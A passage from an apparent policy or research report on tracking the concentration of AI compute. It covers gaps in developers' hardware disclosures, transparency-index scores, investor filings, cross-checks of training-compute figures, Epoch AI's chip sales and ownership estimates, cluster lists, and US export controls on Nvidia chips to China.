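The computation can be considerable. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a study that puts one billion tokens through a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is nearly as much as an experiment that runs eight A100s for three days at 40% utilization, but only the A100 experiment can produce a hardware record.

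This gap lowers the total whether a monitor counts compute by owner or by user, but its effect on measured concentration differs. A few large companies own the missing compute, so a count by owner probably understates concentration. A count by user would assign the same compute to the researchers who paid for it, many of whom are at universities.

The disclosure rate can also fall as more papers rely entirely on paid services, even if every author with a GPU names it, because these papers are counted as naming no chip. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes their recent figures harder to interpret than the early ones. They do not count these papers as having zero capacity, because that would wrongly suggest that the research needed no compute. Authors sometimes report what they paid or how many tokens they used, and Hao and colleagues asked for the cost in dollars in their survey. But prices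 include a profit margin and change often, and converting them into FLOP would require details about the model that its developer seldom publishes.

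## What AI companies do not publish

A conference paper that omits its hardware can at least be compared with similar papers that report theirs. But for many of the most capable models, no published document lists the chips used to train them, so extraction software cannot recover this information. These models come mostly from the companies with the most compute.

### Scoring companies on nine compute questions

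*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their flagship model and their practices. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time.

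Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the amount of compute used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the length of the run, the type and number of chips, the provider of the chips, how the company divides its compute among teams, and the run's energy use, water use and carbon emissions. The table groups the companies by how many of the nine they satisfied.

| Companies | Flagship models | Indicators satisfied | What they disclosed |
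|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | Granite 3.3, Palmyra X5 | 9 | All nine details |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 4 | Provider, chips, length of run, division among teams |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | Jamba 1.6, Llama 4 | 2 | Provider and one other detail (for Meta, carbon emissions) |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | Qwen 3, Nova Premier, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 | 1 | Provider |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | Claude 4, Midjourney V7, Medium 3, o3 | 0 | None |

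The companies earned 30 of 117 possible points, 18 of which went to IBM and Writer, a firm that sells language models to businesses. The other eleven companies earned 12 points. Seven of them earned a point for naming their compute provider, six by saying only that they used their own cluster. On the remaining eight indicators, the eleven companies earned 5 of 88 possible points.

At most four of the 13 companies disclosed the type and number of their chips, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final run. The researchers also gave points to companies that published no figure but either said they lacked it and named the supplier who had it, or explained that a contract prevented them from publishing it.

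The average score for compute was 26%. Among the index's major topics, only the properties of training data (15%) and data on how people use the models (25%) scored lower. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were least open about the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

IBM and Writer described comparatively small projects. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer spent about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. Excluding data processing, IBM's whole project cost three times as much as its final run. Writer's cost about 1.25 times as much as its final run. These ratios compare spending rather than compute, but both fall within the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for compute.

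More thorough searching would probably not fill the gaps. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for public information. For five of the six, the agent missed less information than the humans did across all 100 indicators. But on the indicators about how a model was built, which include compute, it added at most one finding per company. This information usually appears in a few long documents, such as model cards, and if it isn't there, it is rarely anywhere else.

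### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score on all 100 indicators was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages measure different things, so the drop does not by itself show that companies became less transparent. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. They also deliberately made several of these stricter. Stanford University (2025) also warned about the change in criteria when it announced the results.

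The 2025 index also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies included in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the drop in the average score.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before. This matters for compute because several companies first disclosed their hardware and training compute in their 2024 reports. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. A reversal like this is better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the average.

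No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. The flagship models it scores date from May 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what companies disclose about their current models.

### Models without a hardware record

Ríos and colleagues searched popular Hugging Face models, which covers many more developers. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and no sign of any chip maker for more than 40%. Some developers in the second group may have named their hardware in a place or form that the program missed. But the program also accepts a mention of CUDA as evidence of Nvidia chips, so the share of models whose developers actually stated their hardware must be lower than the roughly 60% with some sign of a chip maker.

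Downloads are also a poor guide to compute. A small model that runs on a laptop can be downloaded far more often than one that took thousands of chips to train. The sample also includes only models that anyone can download, so it leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

For closed models, Ríos and colleagues used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advances in performance, historical importance or frequent citation. The database lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models, and Ríos and colleagues expect that even fewer had their hardware reported by the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been publicly linked to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model or how much of the work each type did.

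The same database supplies the figures on notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the end of 2025, it listed 84 notable models trained on A100s, 69 on V100s and only 28 on H100s. Part of the difference is that the V100 had been on sale for about five years longer than the H100. But the companies with the most H100s have also become more secretive, so the record probably lags behind the hardware in use. Anyone who took these counts at face value would conclude that AI developers depend mainly on old chips.

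Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot use either of the standard formulas for estimating training compute. They usually cannot consult the training code either, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it.

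Developers rarely publish training-compute figures for their notable models, though neither the Stanford report nor Epoch AI gives a simple count of how many have one. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) examined Epoch AI's data in December 2026 and found that half of the notable models had no compute figure, not even an estimate. Most of these were frontier models. On a timeline of the leading models, none had a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year had an estimate. A figure stated in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, would have counted as coming from the developer.

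Stanford HAI is more optimistic, noting that researchers can estimate training compute even when companies don't report it. This has worked for many older models. But Stanford HAI's data are from February 2026, and Ritchie's later findings suggest that estimates are not keeping up with new releases.

### Reasons for withholding compute figures

Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI companies already track training compute and could publish it whenever they like. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that his company wanted to be "extremely transparent", but it has not published the training compute of its leading models.

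Competition is probably the main reason companies withhold these details. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their heavy investment in compute as an advantage over rivals. A competitor who knows a model's training compute and its performance can work out roughly how efficient the developer's methods are. Rivals then learn that there is a better method to look for if the developer used surprisingly little compute, or how much they must spend to catch up if it used a great deal.

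Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose their training data, which also makes their compute harder to estimate. The formula that multiplies parameters by training tokens requires the amount of data, which only five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed.

Security is a weaker explanation. Anthropic and Google cite it as a reason for withholding some of the information in the index. It may justify hiding a data centre's layout, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing a model's total FLOP. Both companies described how they protect their models from theft, which seems more sensitive.

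Chinese developers have an additional reason, since naming an export-controlled chip could expose them or their suppliers.

Hardware is also harder to describe when a company uses several types of chip. In an announcement about its partnership with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A complete record would need the number and running time of each type. Disclosure therefore takes more work, but it is still possible. For example, Epoch AI's database lists both Trainium and Nvidia hardware for Amazon's Nova Pro.

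How much a company discloses also depends on who its customers are. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon mainly sell their models to other businesses, and on average they earned about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing how they built their models. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, which gives it a reason to ask questions that most chatbot users don't have.

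Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on each company's own priorities, because IBM satisfied all nine compute indicators while others satisfied none. This is only partly convincing for compute, since IBM's figures would be of little use to a frontier lab, while the same figures for a leading model could help its rivals a great deal. IBM's example shows that a company can collect and publish these details, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its competitive position.

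### Developers who publish more

Developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, disclose more on average. DeepSeek reported its chips and the length of its training run, and some model cards, such as the two in the European Commission's guidelines, list chip-hours directly.

A monitor can't assume that open models have usable hardware records, because releasing a model openly doesn't oblige a company to explain how it was trained. Alibaba, one of the most influential open developers, satisfied only one of the nine compute indicators, while Writer, whose flagship model is closed, satisfied all nine.

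### Figures from investors' documents and company announcements

Companies that leave compute out of their technical documents sometimes disclose it to investors. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

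Anthropic, which scored zero on compute in the transparency index, thus spent 890 times as much on compute in six months as IBM spent on its whole model. But spending alone isn't enough to calculate the number of chips. If Anthropic had paid $2 per hour for each H100, the money would have covered about a million of them running continuously for six months, or about 680,000 at $3 per hour. These prices are assumptions, and Anthropic uses several types of chips at prices that outsiders don't know.

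Reports of Anthropic's future commitments also vary. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower total than the roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The totals may cover different contracts. Both are for future capacity, so using either as an estimate would overstate the company's current capacity.

A monitor could also learn about a secretive lab's compute from the filings of companies that rent chips to it. According to Techopedia, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic had committed nearly $45 billion over three years to rent computing capacity, or about $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic confirmed the figures.

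AI companies occasionally include chip counts in announcements. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. The announcement gives both the type and number of chips, which many papers do not, but it doesn't give separate figures for training and serving or specify which versions of Claude used the chips. OpenAI disclosed the total electrical power of its data centres, which Epoch AI used to estimate the company's compute.

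These company-wide figures are more useful than hardware statements for measuring concentration because they include chips that never appear in a paper, but they cannot show which chips trained a particular model. Software that extracts chip names and numbers from papers could also extract them from filings and announcements. Anyone monitoring concentration would have to keep the two kinds of records apart, because adding one million Trainium2 chips to the chips in Anthropic's papers could count the same hardware twice.

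### Why missing the largest runs is worse than missing runs at random

If developers omitted hardware details at random, a monitor could correct for the gaps. With records for 90% of models, it could divide the recorded compute by 0.9 and be roughly right on average, although a single missing very large run would still distort the estimate. If the largest runs are the most likely to be missing, this correction underestimates the total.

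Suppose that developers train 100 models. Ninety use 10²² FLOP each, nine use 10²⁴ each and one uses 10²⁶, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developers of the ten largest models publish nothing, the monitor has records for 90% of the models but less than 1% of the compute. Dividing the recorded compute by 0.9 to correct for the missing models gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 110 times too low. The monitor would also find that every recorded model used the same amount of compute, when a single unrecorded model accounts for 91% of the total.

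Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 caused emissions equivalent to 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, about 120 times as much as training DeepSeek V3. Emissions are only a rough measure of compute, because they also depend on the source of the electricity and the efficiency of the chips. Even so, one training run like Grok 4's could use more compute than dozens of better-documented runs combined.

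The bias can also grow over time. Language researchers have become much more open about their hardware since 2020, while several frontier labs have disclosed less about their largest models. A dataset built from publications would gain many small users and lose some of the largest. Measured concentration could fall for this reason alone, even if ownership became more concentrated, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest it did.

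## Checking mined figures against independent estimates

A figure mined from publications can be wrong because the software misread a sentence, because the sentence was untrue, or because papers are a poor sample of the world's compute. Accuracy scores such as F1 measure only misreading. A program that copies every number perfectly still copies any errors in the papers and misses labs that don't publish. A monitor needs a second estimate for the same model to test whether a statement is true, and an estimate of the world's AI chips that doesn't come from papers to test whether papers are representative.

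### Estimating one model's compute twice

Some developers of open models publish both chip-hours and the number of training tokens, so a reader can estimate training compute from the hardware and again from the model's size and data. DeepSeek did this in its technical report on V3, from December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek reported that pre-training, the main stage of training, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The size and data give

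6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At their 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most

2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilization of 35%, which is within the typical 30–50% range for large training runs. Meta published the same details for two of its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | FLOP from size and data | Maximum FLOP at 16-bit peak | Implied utilization |
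|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 23% |

The Llama 4 results are below the usual range but still plausible. The formula leaves out some operations, such as comparing tokens with each other, and moving data between chips takes a lot of time in mixture-of-experts models. The chip-hours may also include time when a run stalled or restarted.

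Utilization also depends on the number format used to calculate the peak. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, in which the H800's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was only 17%, so a program that required 30–50% would reject a sound report. There is also little evidence for setting a strict limit. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it analysed why training compute has grown.

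The comparison is best at finding gross errors. The table shows what would happen if an extraction program made various mistakes with DeepSeek's report.

| Mistake | Implied utilization | Detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for a short later stage (119,000) instead of pre-training | 775% | Yes |
| All 671 billion parameters instead of the active ones | 628% | Yes |
| A100 instead of H800 | 110% | Yes |
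| Hours for all training stages (2.788 million) | 33% | No |
| H100 instead of H800 | 35% | No |

The last mistake would matter a great deal to anyone enforcing export controls, but this check can't catch it because the two chips have the same peak 16-bit performance. The check also misses smaller errors in the hours. If any utilization from 20% to 60% counts as plausible, DeepSeek could have reported anything from 1.5 million to 4.6 million chip-hours and still passed the check.

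Unreported experiments don't affect the implied utilization. DeepSeek stated that its figures exclude earlier research and test runs, and its implied utilization would be 35% however many of those there were. A developer could also halve both the tokens and the chip-hours it reports without changing the ratio. A plausible result therefore means that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be incomplete or falsified.

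Epoch AI made a similar comparison for a group of leading models released since 2018. For models with data on chip speed, number of chips and training time, it multiplied the three and found that the product grew by a factor of 4.27 per year. The training compute in its database grew by a factor of 4.17 per year, and the difference is not statistically significant. But when each of the three growth rates is calculated from all the models that report that detail, multiplying the rates gives only about 3.6. Epoch AI attributes this to different gaps in the data for each detail. The closer match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI calculates the training compute of some models from their hardware.

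### Matching models to known clusters

A monitor can also check whether a developer had access to a large enough cluster. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to find the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database as of March 2025. They found a plausible cluster for 12. For three of these, the only evidence of the cluster was the developer's own account of the training run, so the match isn't an independent check. For another three, a known cluster fitted the description, but nobody had confirmed that the developer used it for that model. The 13 runs without a match included GPT-4o and all three Claude models on the list.

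Cluster records are most helpful for companies that publicise their data centres. Grok 3 was easy to match to a cluster because xAI had announced its Colossus cluster in Memphis. The labs that disclose least about their models often have no public cluster record to compare with.

### Chips named in papers

The Compute Index, compiled yearly by Zeta Alpha and the State of AI Report, is the broadest count of chip names in research papers. In the index's 2026 edition, Air Street Press projected 49,339 mentions for the year, 10.7% more than in 2025 and slightly above the previous peak in 2024. Nvidia accounted for 44,715 of them, or about 91%.

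| Chips | Mentions projected for 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all chips | 44,715 | +10.9% |
| Nvidia A100 | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 9,823 | +111% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 6,557 | +9% |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B100, B200, B300) | 902 | about 4.5 times as many |
| Apple | 998 | +35% |
| AMD | 472 | +88% |
| Groq | 264 | +49% |
| Cerebras | 242 | +8% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 213 | +56% |

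Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7%. If the total includes all the groups the index tracks, fewer than 2,300 mentions remain after subtracting those of Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Huawei and the startups, so TPUs make up less than 5% of the total.

Some of the large percentages involve few papers. AMD's 88% increase amounts to 221 mentions and Huawei's 56% increase to 76 mentions, while Nvidia gained about 4,400. A count of names also doesn't show how the hardware was used. As Air Street Press points out, Apple's lead over AMD probably reflects people running models on their own computers rather than training large ones.

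### Different explanations for the dip in 2025

In June 2025, the same index seemed to show a decline. Air Street Press projected 43,300 papers for that year, 11% fewer than in 2024 and the first fall in six years. It attributed the fall mainly to the timing of hardware cycles, since research that began on H100 and H200 clusters in late 2024 would not appear in papers until late 2025. It also suggested that large industrial labs had become more reluctant to publish. More authors were also using paid online services without naming the chips behind them.

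A year later, Air Street Press described 2025 as a pause and attributed the dip to publication timing, online services and a quiet year between hardware generations. It no longer listed reluctance to publish among the likely causes. The 2026 growth rate still implies a dip, with about 44,600 mentions in 2025, 9% below the 2024 total, if the totals cover the same chips.

The rebound is weak evidence about whether frontier labs are publishing less. If the labs had published 500 papers that named chips in 2024 and none in 2026, the total would have fallen by only 1%, and a modest rise in university papers would have hidden the drop. A monitor would have to count the labs' papers separately to find out.

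The number of papers also affects the totals. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. The limit could delay papers or keep some off the server, which would reduce chip mentions even if researchers used the same hardware. Its early effect seems small, since submissions reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). Coauthors can also take turns submitting, which may weaken the limit.

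Forecasts for the end of 2026 are still prone to error because they rely on data from months before the limit began. Comparisons between years should use the share of AI papers that name each chip, since a change in the total number of papers affects the share much less than the count.

### Chips sold

Epoch AI estimates the supply of AI chips mainly from company finances. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of those sold by then, or about 65% of the 20 million. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by United Nations University (UNU), gives a smaller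 total of 17.1 million and an Nvidia share of over 60%.

Google's share of AI compute looks very different from its share of mentions in publications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs provide almost 4 million of them.

| Chip maker | Share of mentions in papers, 2026 | Share of computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 |
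|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 91% | about 65% |
| Google | under 5% | about 20% |
| Amazon | not counted separately | about 5% |
| Huawei | 0.4% | at most about 5% |
| Apple | 2% | not included |

The figure for Amazon is based on the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that the company said it had deployed by early 2026, each about two thirds as fast as an H100. The upper limit for Huawei is the combined share of all Chinese owners, which also includes their Nvidia and AMD chips.

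The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared shares) for chip makers is about 0.82 when shares are measured by mentions in papers, but about 0.47 when they are measured by capacity. Counting mentions therefore overstates concentration among chip makers, but it probably understates concentration among organisations, because the largest users of chips disclose the least.

### Why Nvidia's share is higher in papers

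The index counts papers rather than chips, so a maker with many small customers gets more mentions than one with a few large ones. Nvidia sells to almost anyone, from students with a gaming card to cloud companies, so its chips appear in papers from thousands of groups. Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs. Other researchers could rent them, but most of the capacity stayed with Google and a few large customers. If Google added a million TPUs for its own products, the number of mentions might not change.

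The two datasets also include different products. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs, but the index has over 6,500 mentions of the RTX 4090 alone. Removing that card lowers Nvidia's share of the index only from 91% to 89%, so this difference explains little of the gap.

The type of organisation matters more. In the clusters that Pilz and colleagues recorded, companies' share of total performance grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by universities and governments fell below 20%. Companies use much of their capacity to serve customers or select advertisements, which doesn't produce papers.

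Frontier labs are also buying a wider range of chips than researchers name in their papers. The State of AI Report tracks contracts that disclose capacity in gigawatts. By October 2026, about 65% of OpenAI's contracted capacity and 90% of Anthropic's was for non-Nvidia chips. Most of the contract figures are upper limits for capacity that doesn't exist yet, so they are evidence of the labs' plans rather than their current hardware. If the labs carry out these plans, the gap between the chips named in papers and those in use will probably widen.

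### How long new chips take to appear in papers

Papers also reflect an older generation of hardware. The table compares mentions with the sales history in Epoch AI's documentation.

| Nvidia chips | First shipped | Role in Nvidia's AI chip sales | Mentions projected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | Dominant until late 2022 | 15,327 |
| H100 and H200 | Late 2022 | About 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 | 9,823 |
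| Blackwell | Late 2024 | Majority by mid-2025 | 902 |

By January 2023, Nvidia was already earning much more from the H100 than from the A100, but papers still mention the A100 more often in 2026. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), yet its mentions in papers were still doubling.

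Publication delays account for only part of this. Sales figures count new chips, while papers mention whatever chips researchers are using, which may be several years old. Total sales to date are a fairer comparison, but the A100 is behind on that measure too. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Nvidia made 1.5 to 3 million A100s, while Epoch AI estimates that it had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025.

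The most likely remaining explanation is that universities get new chips later than large companies. In January 2025, when Blackwell had just started shipping, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had reportedly each ordered at least $10 billion worth. This lag distorts measures of concentration because the chips missing from papers are the fastest ones, and a few large buyers own most of them.

### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

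Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so disagreement with them doesn't necessarily mean that the papers are misleading. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. The estimated price of an H100 or H200 sold in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000.

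Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had sold 4 million H100-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which is a good result for such an indirect method. The H100-generation estimate is a weaker test because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its price ranges.

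Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates the number from Google's spending on the chips and their price. It estimates the spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and the price from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that its Amazon estimates are the least certain.

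These uncertainties are too small to explain the gap between papers and sales. For Nvidia to hold 91% of capacity with 13 million H100-equivalents, all other makers combined could have sold only 1.3 million. Even if Nvidia had sold 1.5 times as much as Epoch AI estimates, the others could have sold no more than 1.9 million, but the lower end of the range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 million.

The data on owners involve more judgment. Nvidia tells investors that a few large cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the total using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown quickly. The results therefore can't independently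 confirm Nvidia's statements. They also leave out smuggled chips, which probably makes China's share of just over 5% somewhat too low.

Ownership data, unlike papers, can be used to estimate how concentrated the ownership of AI compute is. If Google owns 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four large companies own 46% between them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for owners is at least 0.115, however the remaining 29% is divided. That is equivalent to no more than nine equal owners.

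For users of compute, the quality of the evidence varies between labs. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 capacity equals 1.74 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million. For 2024 the two methods are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

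The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how investors see its rival. The memo's figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's data centres for Anthropic provide some support for the memo's figure, since one campus in Indiana alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

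Besides Google DeepMind, the data cover two other labs that belong to larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has 996,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI has 615,000. The range for Meta's lab, from 606,000 to 1.64 million, is much wider than SpaceXAI's because outsiders don't know how Meta divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

### What cluster lists cover

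Lists of actual clusters are far from complete, so they are not necessarily more reliable than calculations from revenue. Pilz and colleagues searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and used GPT-4o to extract possible clusters from over 20,000 websites. They added systems from public rankings and Epoch AI's database of models, then looked up the details by hand. Their dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025.

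| Chips | In the dataset | Estimated production by 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 234,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | over 4 million | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | 2,000 | over 200,000 | under 1.5% |

Coverage also varies by company, from 43% of Meta's H100s to 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Nvidia and AMD want to advertise successful projects to future customers, but Google used most of its TPUs itself and had less reason to publicise them.

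Pilz and colleagues nevertheless consider the overall distribution broadly representative. This seems doubtful for the split between chip makers, since TPUs make up about 8% of the chips in the dataset but at least 30% of those in their production estimates. The country shares are also uncertain. China has 15% of the performance in the dataset, but only about 5% in Epoch AI's later ownership data. Some of that gap may arise because the dataset is older and counts chips by location rather than ownership.

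Epoch AI has since stopped maintaining the dataset. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* labels it as deprecated and refers readers to a newer database of data centres that uses satellite images.

The Compute Index's own list of clusters is also incomplete. In July 2026 it included about 461,000 H100-generation chips in operation, roughly a tenth of the number sold. The list can change abruptly. The July edition recorded about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell chips (Blackwell chips combined with an Nvidia processor) in operation worldwide. By October, State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* listed 550,000 at xAI's Colossus 2 alone, based on a social media post by Elon Musk.

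These sources also overlap. Epoch AI's cluster data come partly from machine-learning papers, and the Compute Index cites Epoch AI for its count of 42,000 chips in a CoreWeave cluster. If a paper, a cluster list and an index report the same number, they may all be repeating one company announcement. A monitor should trace each figure to its original source before treating agreement as confirmation. Chip sales figures are the most useful check because they come mainly from financial data, which don't depend on what researchers write.

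### Testing extraction on models with known compute

Chen and colleagues tested their software against human readers, and Hao and colleagues also compared its results with authors' answers to a survey. Neither team tested whether software can recover the training compute of models whose compute is already known. Such a test would measure the error in the final estimate, after every step from reading the text to multiplying the numbers.

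The researchers would first need reliable figures for comparison. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, but many of its figures come from the same papers that the software would read, so agreement with those figures would only show that the software had repeated Epoch AI's calculation. Better figures would come from developers' usage logs, or from disclosures outside the papers, such as the training compute that AI21 Labs reported for the transparency index in 2024.

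The researchers would then remove any direct statement of training compute from the papers, model cards and code before giving them to the software. The people running the software should not see the correct figures until it has finished. If the software uses a language model, that model may have memorized the training compute of famous models, so the researchers should test it on models released after its training data ends, or remove the models' names.

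For each model, the researchers would calculate the factor by which the estimate was too high or too low. They should count missing estimates separately and report what share of the total known compute the software recovered, because the software could be accurate for every model it covers and still miss the largest ones.

An average over all models would also hide differences between groups, so the researchers should break the results down by model size and type of developer. With 50 models in a group, they could estimate the share of accurate results to within about 14 percentage points. Three sizes and three types of developer (universities, companies with open models and companies with closed ones) would make nine groups and require up to 450 models, though some groups would be nearly empty, since universities don't train models on the scale of GPT-4.

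Closed models would be the hardest to include, because only their developers know the correct figures. A regulator with access to those figures could run the test and publish the size of the errors without revealing any company's compute.

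## Searching Chinese publications for export-controlled chips

Enforcing export controls can start with much less evidence than measuring concentration, which requires a nearly complete record of who has which chips. A single paper may show that a Chinese institution has used a chip it cannot legally buy. Journalists and researchers have been searching Chinese papers, code and purchasing records for such chips for several years, and this use of the method has the longest public record.

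### Which chips the United States restricts

In August 2022, the US government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China. The Japan Times (2022) reported soon afterwards that leading Chinese universities and state research institutes already relied on the A100. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) reports that Nvidia then sold modified versions in China, the A800 and H800, until an October 2023 rule restricted those too. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) explains that the US halted sales of Nvidia's next chip for China, the much slower H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

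The H200, a successor to the H100, needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse one and introduced case-by-case review.

| Chip | Legal sale to ordinary buyers in China |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until August 2022 |
| H100 | Never |
| A800, H800 | Until October 2023 |
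| H20 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Only with a licence, which the US has granted in some cases since January 2026 |

Few licensed H200s have reached China. In July 2026, a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries then reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Organisations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, face separate restrictions, and the US normally refuses them licences even if other Chinese buyers have them.

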